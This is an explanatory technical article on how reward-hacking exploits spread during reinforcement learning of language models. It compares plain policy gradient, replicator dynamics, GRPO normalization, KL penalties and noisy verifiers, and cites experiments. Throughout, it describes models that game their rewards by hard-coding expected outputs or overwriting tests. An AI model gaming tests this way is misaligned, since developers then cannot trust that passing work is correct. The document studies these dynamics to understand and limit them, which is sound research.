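# How PPO Clipping, GRPO Normalization, Adam and Reward Whitening Change the Spread of a Reward Exploit

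## How a rewarded behavior spreads under the plain policy gradient

Reward hacking occurs when a reinforcement learning system earns a high reward without doing the task its designers intended. For example, a language model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests can hard-code the expected outputs or overwrite the tests, and earn as much reward as it would for a correct solution. Such a behavior is called an exploit. It may appear in one response out of a thousand at the start of training and in most responses by the end. How quickly it spreads depends partly on the algorithm that uses rewards to update the model.

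Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. At each step, the training program samples a batch of responses (rollouts), scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update weights each rollout by its advantage, a positive or negative number that is usually the rollout's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. The plain policy gradient, the simplest update rule, moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, with no further adjustment to the rewards or the step.

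In practice, training adds several steps to this rule. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO) as allowing the updated policy to deviate only slightly from the policy that produced the rollouts. PPO enforces this limit by clipping, which drops a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so the reward's scale has little effect on the step size. Whitening rescales rewards or advantages across a whole batch of prompts to a fixed spread, usually with zero mean.

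Without these additions, the update is the plain policy gradient. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that PPO's clipped rule reduces to the ordinary policy gradient when the policy being updated is still the one that generated the rollouts, and that GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives a gradient estimate proportional to an unbiased one. The plain gradient is therefore the natural baseline for judging whether each addition slows, caps or speeds up the growth of an exploit.

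### A model with two behaviors

The simplest useful model sorts every response to a prompt into two classes, the exploit and everything else. Let x be the exploit's share, the probability that the policy produces it, and let x0 be its share at the start of training. The reward gap Δ is the exploit's average reward minus r, the average reward of everything else. The policy's expected reward is then r + Δx.

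Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates unrestricted numbers called logits and divides each result by the total. With only two behaviors, the exploit's share x depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds of the exploit, z = ln(x/(1 − x)). Training changes x by changing z. A share of 1% corresponds to a z of about −4.6, a share of 50% to zero, and a share of 99% to about 4.6.

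Treating whole responses as two competing types works well for a language model that Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, even though the model generates one token at a time. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on transcripts from two scripted characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt is tagged A and refuses when it is tagged B; "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model wrote as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A-tagged questions then raised Alice's share to nearly 100%. Accuracy on A-tagged questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on the same questions with a B tag fell from 40% to zero.

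So reward can select between existing behaviors while leaving the behaviors themselves largely intact. The experiment is much less informative about speed, because the researchers trained with GRPO and started both characters near one half, so neither was a rare behavior of the kind the growth laws below describe.

### The replicator equation and the natural gradient

Evolutionary biology supplies the usual first guess for how x changes over time. Suppose that each type in a population multiplies at a rate equal to its payoff. A type's share then grows in proportion to the share itself and to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the population average. In the two-behavior model the exploit earns r + Δ and the average is r + Δx, which leaves an excess of Δ(1 − x). The result is the replicator equation:

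dx/dt = Δ x(1 − x)

The equation becomes simpler in log-odds. Since a small change in z changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, the replicator equation amounts to dz/dt = Δ. The log-odds climb in a straight line, and x traces the logistic curve, an S shape that starts as exponential growth and flattens as the exploit runs out of other behaviors to displace. The takeover time, in which the share rises from x0 to one half, is the time z needs to climb from its starting value to zero:

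T = ln((1 − x0)/x0)/Δ

Time here means the number of update steps multiplied by the learning rate, in the limit of small steps.

Some learning rules follow this curve. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents the replicator equation as the limit of certain policy updates as the step size shrinks to zero, and cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that establishes this for Cross learning. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), Bernasconi and colleagues formally connected the equation to softmax policy gradients. However, the ordinary softmax gradient differs from the replicator equation by a factor that matters a great deal when the exploit is rare.

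The natural gradient removes the factor x(1 − x). It measures the size of a step by how far the output probabilities move, rather than how far the parameters move. To do this, it divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which is a measure of how sensitive the output distribution is to each parameter. For a single log-odds parameter z, expected reward is r + Δx, so its slope with respect to z is Δx(1 − x). The Fisher information of a two-way choice with log-odds z is x(1 − x). Dividing the slope by the Fisher information gives dz/dt = Δ, which is the replicator equation.

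Barzdukas and colleagues give the same result for any number of behaviors. They find that when the logits of a softmax over fixed behaviors follow the gradient, each logit changes at a rate equal to its behavior's probability times that behavior's advantage. This equation "does not quite recover" the replicator equation, but natural gradient ascent recovers it in full because it cancels the probability factor. They also explain the cancellation geometrically. The replicator equation is steepest ascent on expected reward when distances between probability distributions are measured with the Shahshahani metric, which treats the same change in a probability as a larger distance when that probability is small.

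Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) turned the same observation into an algorithm in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Their method skips the softmax derivative and changes each logit directly by its action's advantage, which is a one-line code change. They prove that this is equivalent to using a natural gradient at the network's output and an ordinary gradient everywhere else, so it avoids inverting the Fisher matrix of the whole network, which is especially compute-intensive for large models. For a single decision in which the learner sees every action's payoff, the method is the same as Hedge, a classic algorithm that weights each action by the exponential of its accumulated payoff.

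The paper's opening example shows the effect of the missing division. A player repeats a coin-matching game against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The softmax policy gradient learns to play heads, and by the time the opponent switches, the probability of tails is so low that its logit barely moves. The player's regret, the shortfall from the best fixed choice in hindsight, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Adding a third action that always loses makes the regret grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge keeps its regret nearly constant in both versions. An exploit at the start of training is like tails after the switch, because it earns more reward than the policy's usual choice but the policy almost never tries it.

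### The plain gradient waits longer and rises more abruptly

Following single rollouts shows where the extra factor comes from. A rollout that contains the exploit pushes z up by (1 − x) times its advantage. A rollout that contains anything else pushes z down by x times its advantage. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the general version, in which the chosen action's logit moves by one minus its probability, times the advantage and the learning rate. Li concludes that rarely chosen actions receive large updates, and for a single rollout that is correct. But an exploit with share x appears in only a fraction x of the rollouts. Weighting both kinds of push by how often they occur gives an average of x(1 − x) times the difference between the two advantages. The baseline cancels from that difference and leaves Δ. Hence

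dz/dt = Δ x(1 − x), and so dx/dt = Δ x²(1 − x)²

One factor of x(1 − x) comes from the softmax, as in the replicator equation. The other arises because the policy generates its own training data, and that data contains few examples of a rare behavior. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) isolate this second effect in *Ray Interference* by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning on the same small problem. When the learner receives the right answer directly, its rate of improvement lacks the extra factor of current performance. A supervised learner shown only examples of the exploit would have dz/dt = 1 − x, and the exploit would grow exponentially from the first step.

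Integrating the plain-gradient law from x0 to one half gives its takeover time:

T = [(1 − 2x0)/(x0(1 − x0)) + 2 ln((1 − x0)/x0)]/Δ

For a small x0 the first term dominates, and the takeover time is close to 1/(x0Δ). A policy that gives the two behaviors separate logits moves z twice as fast, because one logit rises while the other falls. This halves the takeover time without changing the shape of the curve. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses the same gradient, probability times advantage, for any number of actions.

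While the exploit is rare, its share doubles every 0.69/Δ under the replicator equation. Under the plain gradient, doubling from share x takes about 1/(2xΔ), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, unlike in logistic growth. When Δ is 1, going from 1% to 2% takes about 50 units of time, and going from 2% to 4% takes about 25. The table compares the two laws for a single log-odds parameter, with times in units of 1/Δ.

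| Starting share | Takeover time, replicator | Takeover time, plain gradient | Part of the wait spent below 10%, replicator | Part of the wait spent below 10%, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 | 52% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 | 68% | 98.7% |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 10,017 | 76% | 99.9% |

At equal learning rates, an exploit spreads more slowly under the plain gradient than under the logistic curve at every share. The plain gradient's steepest slope, at a share of one half, is Δ/16, against Δ/4 for the logistic curve. Its rise is abrupt only relative to the long wait before it. If the learning rates are tuned so that the exploit goes from 1% to one half in 100 steps under both laws, the logistic share crosses one half at about 1.1 percentage points per step and the plain-gradient share at about 6.8. On a chart, the plain-gradient exploit rate would look like a long flat stretch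 followed by something close to a jump, with little of the logistic curve's gradual rise.

Absolute takeover times are of limited use for comparing real training runs, because the learning rate of a network with billions of parameters doesn't translate simply into the units of a two-behavior model. Ratios are more useful. If two runs differ only in the exploit's starting share, x0, the learning rate and reward gap scale both takeover times equally and cancel. When x0 falls from 1% to 0.1%, takeover time grows about 1.5-fold under the replicator equation (from 4.6 to 6.9) and about 9.4-fold under the plain gradient (from 108 to 1,013). Other training rules can be compared by the same ratio, where a value near 1.5 means the rule has removed the penalty on rare behaviors and a value near 9.4 means it has kept it. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation falls in between, since it makes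 a rare exploit grow at a rate proportional to the three-halves power of its share. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO with noise-free rewards as a replicator-type drift, but this intermediate exponent is a reason to treat that description with care.

Suppose developers cut an exploit's initial rate tenfold, for example by first fine-tuning the model on clean solutions. The exploit would then take more than nine times as long to spread under the plain gradient, compared with 1.5 times as long if training followed the replicator equation. The longer delay could easily keep an exploit that would otherwise have taken over from becoming visible before the run ends.

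### Starting shares and sampling luck

Real policies have more than two behaviors, and adding a third reveals another difference between the two laws. Geodesic Research, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome of training, published a toy model with three actions. The first fails the task and earns 0. The second is a faithful attempt, which succeeds on 80% of tasks and so earns 0.8 on average. The third is a hack, which always passes and earns 1. The policy is a softmax over the three actions and initially fails most of the time.

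Geodesic found that, with exact gradients, the starting probabilities determine what the policy learns first. If the hack and the faithful attempt start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the policy learns the faithful solution, stays near it for a while, and then shifts sharply toward the hack if training continues. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in this model, following the continuous gradient always leads to the highest-reward action, but a finite run can stop well before that.

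The growth laws explain why the hack can lose ground before it takes over. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of hacks to faithful attempts would rise steadily from the first step, at a rate fixed by the 0.2 difference in their rewards. Under the plain gradient, each logit moves in proportion to its own probability times its own advantage. Early on, when the average reward is still near zero, the advantages are about 1 for the hack and 0.8 for the faithful attempt, so the hack gains on the faithful attempt only if its share is more than 0.8 times as large. Below that threshold, it loses ground at first. Once the faithful solution dominates, there are again effectively two behaviors, but the reward gap between them is 0.2, compared with 1 between the hack and outright failure. For a hack at 1%, the smaller gap lengthens the single-parameter takeover time from 108 to about 541. A model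 that is good at the intended task is therefore better protected, because the exploit has a smaller reward advantage and is sampled less often.

If the two solutions earn exactly the same reward, the protection can be permanent. Their advantages are then always equal, and the plain gradient moves the logit of the more common one faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two best behaviors are equally rewarded, the probability ratio of the initially more common one to the other strictly increases, whereas the replicator equation would keep it constant. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. It also favors an exploit that passes the same tests as a correct solution, if the exploit starts out more common.

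The results above describe average updates, but actual training uses a finite number of rollouts. Geodesic also simulated that case with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group. Geodesic describes RLOO as GRPO with a single update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. With small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point had widely different outcomes. Some starting points that led to the faithful solution under exact gradients now led to the hack in a fraction of runs, because a hack happened to appear in an early group and the update made further hacks more likely.

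Chance can play a large role while the exploit is rare. When the exploit's share is 0.1%, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one exploit about 0.8% of the time, and at 1% about 7.7% of the time. In the toy model, a group without any exploit leaves the exploit's logit unchanged. At such low shares, the smooth curve from the previous equations is an average over many steps in which the logit stays the same and a few in which it jumps.

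The plain gradient also makes the timing of the jumps more sensitive to early luck. Suppose a lucky early draw doubles the exploit's share from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected remaining wait falls by half under the plain gradient, but by only a tenth under the replicator equation. The plain-gradient model therefore predicts variation between otherwise identical runs. This agrees at least qualitatively with *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which found that repeated coding runs with one training recipe differ in when hacking becomes dominant. *SimHack* also found that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine when this happens, which is harder to reconcile with a model in which x0 and Δ determine everything except luck. Geodesic states that its simulations rest on the softmax form and a single task, and offers them as aids to intuition rather than as evidence about language models.

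### Prompts that share parameters

The restriction to a single task is the main weakness of the two-behavior model. It gives each prompt its own log-odds, as though training on one prompt left every other prompt untouched, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Schaul and colleagues worked out the smallest case in which this matters. Their learner faces two situations with two actions each, and a different action is right in each situation. Every log-odds value is the sum of a parameter specific to the situation and a bias common to both. With J1 and J2 as the probabilities of the right action in the two situations, the exact dynamics of J1 under the plain gradient are

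dJ1/dt = 2 J1²(1 − J1)² − J1(1 − J1) J2(1 − J2)

and those of J2 follow by swapping the labels. The squared term is the plain-gradient law from above, with a factor of 2 because two parameters feed each log-odds. The subtracted term is interference through the common bias. Progress in one situation can stall or reverse progress in the other, and the learner masters them one at a time with a long plateau in between.

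An exploit such as overwriting the tests is usually rewarded on many prompts at once, so training on one prompt speeds up its spread on the others instead of interfering with it. In the equations for two prompts, the minus sign becomes a plus when both reward the same behavior. If the exploit's share is 0.1% on the first prompt and one half on the second, the contribution that reaches the first prompt through the common bias is about 125 times as large as the contribution from its own rollouts. The larger contribution is proportional to the exploit's share on the first prompt rather than to the square of that share, so the rare exploit grows roughly exponentially until the contribution fades as the exploit saturates on the second prompt. A few susceptible prompts can therefore remove much of the long delay that the single-prompt model predicts for the rest.

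Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, treat shared parameters in general, for a verifier that gives correct answers and exploits the same reward. Let p be the fraction of responses that the verifier accepts, q the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits, and z, in this case, the log-odds of exploits against correct answers. Write s_H, s_G and s_N for the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of exploits, correct answers and rejected answers. Under the plain gradient in continuous time,

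dz/dt = p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²]

The term with q is the familiar feedback. It is never negative and grows as exploits become more common. The dot product measures leakage, meaning whether parameter changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers. If the three classes have separate logits and no shared parameters, the bracket equals 2q − 1, so exploits become more common relative to correct answers only when they already form the majority of accepted responses. Moya and colleagues simulated a policy whose parameters are shared across all contexts, starting with exploits at 30% of accepted responses. That fraction grew, whereas it would have shrunk without sharing. Correctness rose for a time and then declined while the verifier's reward kept improving.

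Whether sharing helps or hinders an exploit in a particular language model has to be measured, and evidence from coding tasks suggests that it helps. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to training runs and used it to estimate how strongly reinforcing a hack on one programming problem raises hacking on the others. The problems with the largest estimated influence produced hardcoded answers and similar shortcuts, and they were not simply the problems with the most frequent failures. Two training sets with the same average starting share may therefore differ in how many prompts can spread the exploit to the rest, so the average can be a poor predictor of takeover time.

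## A two-behavior model of GRPO: dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO differs from the plain policy gradient mainly in dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues study this rule, group normalization, with a bandit model, which treats a whole response as a single choice among a few behaviors, each with its own chance of earning a reward. Their main case has two behaviors, correct and incorrect answers. The same equations describe an exploit if it takes the place of correct answers in the model, always earns 1, and competes with responses that earn 0.

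### The three-halves law

Consider first a group so large that its mean and standard deviation match those of the policy. The reward is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its mean is x and its standard deviation is √(x(1 − x)). After the division, an exploit has an advantage of √((1 − x)/x), and everything else has an advantage of −√(x/(1 − x)). As under the plain gradient, the log-odds move by x(1 − x) times the difference between the two advantages. That difference used to be 1 and is now 1/√(x(1 − x)). Hence

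dz/dt = √(x(1 − x)), and so dx/dt = [x(1 − x)]^(3/2)

The exponent is halfway between the plain gradient's 2 and the replicator equation's 1. Dividing by the variance, x(1 − x), would lower the exponent by 1 and give the replicator equation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so dividing by it lowers the exponent by only 1/2.

Integrating from x0 to one half gives the takeover time:

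T = 2(1 − 2x0)/√(x0(1 − x0))

An exploit that starts at 1% needs 19.7 units of time to reach one half, and one that starts at 0.1% needs 63.2. Starting at a tenth of the share therefore makes the wait about 3.2 times as long, compared with 1.5 times under the replicator equation and 9.4 times under the plain gradient. While the exploit is rare, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the learning rate is set so that the exploit goes from 1% to one half in 100 steps, its share is growing by about 2.5 percentage points per step when it reaches one half, compared with 1.1 for the logistic curve and 6.8 for the plain gradient.

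The reward gap Δ cancels out of these formulas. If the exploit earned 0.01 instead of 1 and everything else still earned 0, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the gap, and the advantages would stay the same. A penalty that halves the exploit's reward halves the speed at which the exploit spreads under the plain gradient, but it has no effect on that speed under group normalization as long as the exploit is the only source of variation in reward.

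The effect is clearest in a group of two rollouts, the smallest possible. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantage is then just the sign of the reward difference, +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse. A pair contains one exploit and one other response with probability 2x(1 − x), and such a pair moves the log-odds by one half. The average movement is therefore x(1 − x), which is the plain law with a reward gap of 1, whatever the real gap is. A rare exploit still spreads slowly at first, as it does under the plain gradient, and the only difference is that the size of the reward gap no longer matters.

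### Groups of eight and groups of sixty-four

Real groups are small, so a rare exploit is usually absent from them. Suppose one of eight attempts at a coding problem overwrites the tests and passes, while the other seven fail. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The exploit's advantage is 7/8 divided by √7/8, which is √7, or about 2.65. Each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. If the exploit's share is 1%, the exploit contributes 0.99 × 2.65 and each failure contributes 0.01 × 0.38. Averaging these contributions over the eight attempts gives a step of 0.33 in the log-odds. With mean subtraction alone, the step would be 7/64, or 0.11.

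The step equals the group's standard deviation, and this is no coincidence. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the GRPO update on a prompt is exactly the group's standard deviation times a contrast, namely the average direction that favors the rewarded responses minus the average direction that favors the others. In the two-behavior model the contrast is 1. A group with k exploits among G rollouts therefore moves the log-odds by

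√(k(G − k))/G

and by the square of that quantity if training subtracts the mean but skips the division. Unanimous groups, with k equal to 0 or G, produce no movement under either rule.

When the share x is well below 1/G, nearly every group that contains an exploit contains exactly one. Such a group produces a step of √(G − 1)/G and occurs with probability Gx, so the average step is √(G − 1)x, and the growth of a rare exploit is again proportional to the square of its share. When the reward gap is 1, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies both the speed of this growth and the size of each lucky jump by G/√(G − 1), compared with mean subtraction alone. This factor is about 3 for groups of 8 and about 8 for groups of 64.

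Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about single responses in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. Among groups with mixed rewards, if a prompt's success rate is below 1/G, the average normalized advantage of a success is smaller than the large-group formula gives. For an exploit at 1%, the formula gives an advantage of about 10, but a lone success in a group of eight receives at most 2.65. Yang and colleagues consider this a defect because it gives correct answers to hard questions too little weight, and they propose a correction that increases that weight. Since the correction depends on rewards, it would presumably increase the weight of a rare exploit too.

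This table gives takeover times for the two-behavior model with a reward gap of 1, calculated by averaging the exact group step over all values of k. Each unit of time is one group update at a learning rate of 1.

| Update rule | From 1% | From 0.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 19.7 | 63.2 | 3.2 |
| GRPO, groups of 64 | 22.7 | 142 | 6.3 |
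| GRPO, groups of 8 | 43.6 | 387 | 8.9 |
| Plain gradient | 108 | 1,013 | 9.4 |

At a common group size of 8, GRPO considerably reduces the number of updates an exploit needs to spread, but it keeps most of the plain gradient's disadvantage for rare behaviors. Larger groups reduce that number further but use more rollouts per update. Measured in rollouts, a rare exploit spreads more slowly in groups of 64 than in groups of 8, taking about 9,100 rollouts (142 updates × 64) instead of about 3,100 (387 updates × 8).

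Unanimous groups cause most of the delay, and they are common in real training. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with groups of 8 and found that only 46% and 53% of groups on math problems had mixed rewards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. If the trainer redraws the same prompt until an exploit appears, each group it keeps moves the log-odds of a rare exploit by about the same amount, however rare the exploit is. Log-odds that change at a constant rate follow the replicator equation. With groups of 8, the exploit would then take over in only about 12 updates from a starting share of 1% and 19 from 0.1%, although at 0.1% the trainer would discard about 125 groups for each one it kept. Practical systems limit the number of redraws, which restores much of the delay.

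Bay and Yearick tested the effect of the division in a controlled simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own log-odds, using groups of 8 and 150 training steps. The starting success rates came from Big-Math, a large collection of math problems. For the quarter of prompts with the lowest starting success rates, GRPO raised the average success rate to 99%, while mean subtraction alone raised it to 88%. Resampling unanimous groups was fastest but used 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation does not specify what the rewarded behavior is, so these figures apply equally to a rare correct answer and a rare exploit.

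Some evidence also suggests that calculations of this kind describe real models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a bonus for diverse answers, under which training settles at a stable balance between two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts the predicted balance by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift rises and falls with group size. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with groups of 4 and 8 ended within 0.01 of the predictions. The experiment confirms the predictions of where training settles, but does not show how quickly it gets there.

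### Verifiers that make mistakes

Rad and colleagues developed their model to study unreliable verifiers, such as test suites that miss bugs. The true-positive rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. The first minus the second, J, is the average reward gap between correct and incorrect answers. If c is the share of correct answers and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward, the large-group law becomes

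dc/dt = (J/σ)[c(1 − c)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is positive, meaning the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, accuracy eventually rises to 100%, however noisy the verifier is. If J is negative, accuracy falls to zero, and if J is zero, accuracy has no systematic trend. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case by saying that noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result.

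A verifier's errors affect speed through σ as well as J. Their estimate that a verifier with J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one ignores the change in σ. If correct answers are rare and the verifier's only error is to reject half of them, J is 0.5, but the reward also varies less, so the slowdown is about 1.4-fold. If the verifier instead accepts some incorrect answers, the reward keeps varying even when correct answers are almost absent, so its standard deviation no longer shrinks with c and growth from a rare start is again proportional to c². The three-halves law therefore holds only if the verifier gives the common behavior almost the same reward every time.

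To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results at chosen error rates. They used GRPO with groups of 8 and no penalty for drifting from the original model, trained for 1,410 steps, and repeated each setting five times. Accuracy on held-out problems began at about 12.8%. The table shows the measured change beside the starting speed that the two-behavior model gives at that accuracy, relative to a perfect verifier.

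| False positives, false negatives | J | Measured change in accuracy (points) | Calculated speed, very large groups | Calculated speed, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 1.0 | +8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20%, 10% | 0.7 | +5.8 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 0%, 70% | 0.3 | +3.2 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 70%, 0% | 0.3 | +1.8 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 50% | −0.1 | −12.6 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

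The sign of J predicts the direction of change in every row where J is not zero. For positive J, the calculation for groups of 8 also ranks the gains correctly and comes close to their actual sizes, which are 0.73, 0.40 and 0.23 of the gain with a perfect verifier. The large-group calculation wrongly predicts equal gains for the second and third rows. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the calculation assumes that every problem has the same starting accuracy.

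The two verifiers with J of 0.3 are a useful check on the theory. Rad and colleagues explain the gap between their results with formulas for the end of training, when errors shrink as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer and as 1/t otherwise. Those formulas predict that the verifier with 70% false positives would do better, but it did worse. The learning speeds at the start of training predict the correct order, and at 15% accuracy the model was still much closer to the start of learning than to the end.

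In the last row, the one setting where training favored wrong answers, the two-behavior model got the direction right but badly underestimated the speed. With a J of −0.1, accuracy should have fallen at about a twelfth of the speed at which a perfect verifier raised it, but it collapsed to 0.16%. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing language model wrote longer responses that ran past the token limit and automatically scored zero, which would push J down further.

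The random-error model also assumes that all incorrect answers have the same chance of acceptance, but an exploit can be accepted more often than other incorrect answers. A test suite that rejects nearly every wrong program and accepts 90% of correct ones has a J close to 0.9, yet a program that overwrites the tests might pass every time and so earn more on average than a correct program. A positive average J doesn't rule this out, so the calculation has to treat the exploit as a separate behavior.

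### Honest successes and hard prompts

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a successful response depends only on R, the average reward on the prompt. For large groups, Mroueh (2025) gives this advantage as √((1 − R)/R) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A full-reward exploit has an advantage of about 4.4 on a prompt where 5% of responses pass, 1 where half pass, and 0.33 where 90% pass. An honest success on the same prompt has the same advantage, because the verifier gives it the same reward.

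Group normalization multiplies all the advantages on a prompt by the same number. In large groups, this changes how fast the policy moves on that prompt but not the path it takes. The division doesn't help an exploit gain on honest solutions that earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues show that among equally rewarded behaviors with separate logits, the one that is most common at the start displaces the others, as it does under the plain gradient.

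The losing exploit can still become more frequent early in training before it disappears, because both kinds of success take probability from failures. Let h be the share of honest successes, and suppose that the exploit is much rarer and that failures have a single logit. The gradient then keeps the exploit's share proportional to √(h(1 − h)). If honest successes start at 5%, the exploit's share more than doubles by the time they reach 50%, and returns to its starting value when they reach 95%.

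An exploit that passes more reliably than honest attempts takes over, and dividing by the standard deviation speeds it up. In the earlier example, the hack always passes and honest attempts pass 80% of the time. A hack starting at 1% needs about 541 units of time to take over under the plain gradient and about 212 with group normalization in large groups. The speedup is roughly 2.5-fold however rare the hack is, because the honest attempts keep the standard deviation near 0.4. A hack that is ten times rarer still takes about 9.5 times as long, so mixed honest results restore nearly all of the relative slowdown from rarity, even in very large groups.

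The exploit gains more on harder prompts. If honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the reward gap is 0.95, compared with 0.2 on the 80% prompt, and a rare exploit grows 4.75 times as fast under the plain gradient. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises that ratio to 8.7 in large groups and about 5.6 in groups of 8. GRPO therefore adds most to an exploit's lead on prompts where the model almost never earns an honest reward.

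### A penalty for leaving the original model

Many GRPO runs subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the objective. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training, and a coefficient β sets its strength. Mroueh asks what happens if each round of training solves the penalized problem completely, with the advantages held at their values from the previous round. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the log-odds of success after round n are

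z_n = z_ref + 1/(β√(p(1 − p)))

where z_ref is the log-odds under the reference model and p is the probability of success after the previous round. The second term is always positive, so every point at which the recursion can settle has a higher success rate than the reference model. Mroueh calls this success amplification. The proof uses only the reward, so it covers exploits as well as correct answers.

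In this idealized version, unlike in the laws above, a rarer success makes the next step larger. With β of 5 and a starting success rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a success rate of 35% after one round, about 0.15% after the second, because a 35% rate makes the advantages small, and 14% after the third. Mroueh plots this case as one that fails to converge. An ordinary gradient step cannot raise the rate this much, because the rare success must first appear among the samples.

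Mroueh's recursion also differs from the softmax gradient when exploits and honest solutions earn the same reward. It multiplies the reference probability of every successful response by the same factor, so the ratio of exploits to honest solutions stays the same as in the reference model, and a common honest solution doesn't crowd out the exploit.

Gradient training can stop at the same points as Mroueh's recursion. In the two-behavior model, the reward moves the log-odds by √(x(1 − x)), and the penalty pulls them back by βx(1 − x)(z − z_ref). Setting these equal gives the formula above with x in place of p. Rad and colleagues weight the penalty differently and find a single equilibrium strictly between 0 and 1, whereas there can be several with the weighting used here.

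Under the equilibrium condition, keeping an exploit that starts at 1% from exceeding 2% requires a penalty coefficient β of about 1.4 without the division and about 10 with it, in large groups. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default in TRL, a widely used training library, and Ellison and colleagues used 0.001. At such values the penalty may slow an exploit but doesn't usefully limit its final share.

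Mroueh's experiment supports the theory's general direction more than its numbers. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with β of 0.1 and groups of 16 raised the average success rate on test questions from 21% to 37.5%. Success quickly reached 100% on some questions and oscillated on others, while questions the reference model never solved stayed largely unsolved. At that β, the recursion predicts near-certain success on any question the model can sometimes solve, so the training run probably fell far short of fully solving each round's optimization problem.

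### An adaptive step size or a bias toward extreme prompts

On a single prompt, the division mostly changes the speed of learning. Across many prompts, it also changes which ones most influence the shared parameters, and researchers disagree about whether that is desirable.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the division a "question-level difficulty bias". Prompts that the model almost always passes or almost always fails have a low standard deviation, so dividing by it gives them extra weight. As a result, the update no longer follows the gradient of average reward. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick calculate that, in large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in success probability by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 4.6 at a success rate of 5% and 2 at 50%. On Big-Math's distribution of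 difficulty, this weighting raises the share of the update that comes from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%.

The effect is much weaker in small groups, because extreme prompts produce so many unanimous groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of 8, those prompts contributed 17.0% of the update with the division and 14.3% without it. The experiment in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* is weak evidence about the division by itself. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math with Dr. GRPO, which also removes a separate division by response length. The main reported benefit was shorter incorrect responses, which removing the length division would be expected to produce.

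Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as an adaptive step size. For a policy that is a softmax over fixed features, with one correct answer per question, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times the variance of that reward. Gradient ascent can safely take larger steps where curvature is low, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger on prompts with low variance. If prompts also do not interfere with one another, the paper's guarantee for GRPO is better than its guarantee for the undivided gradient whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4.

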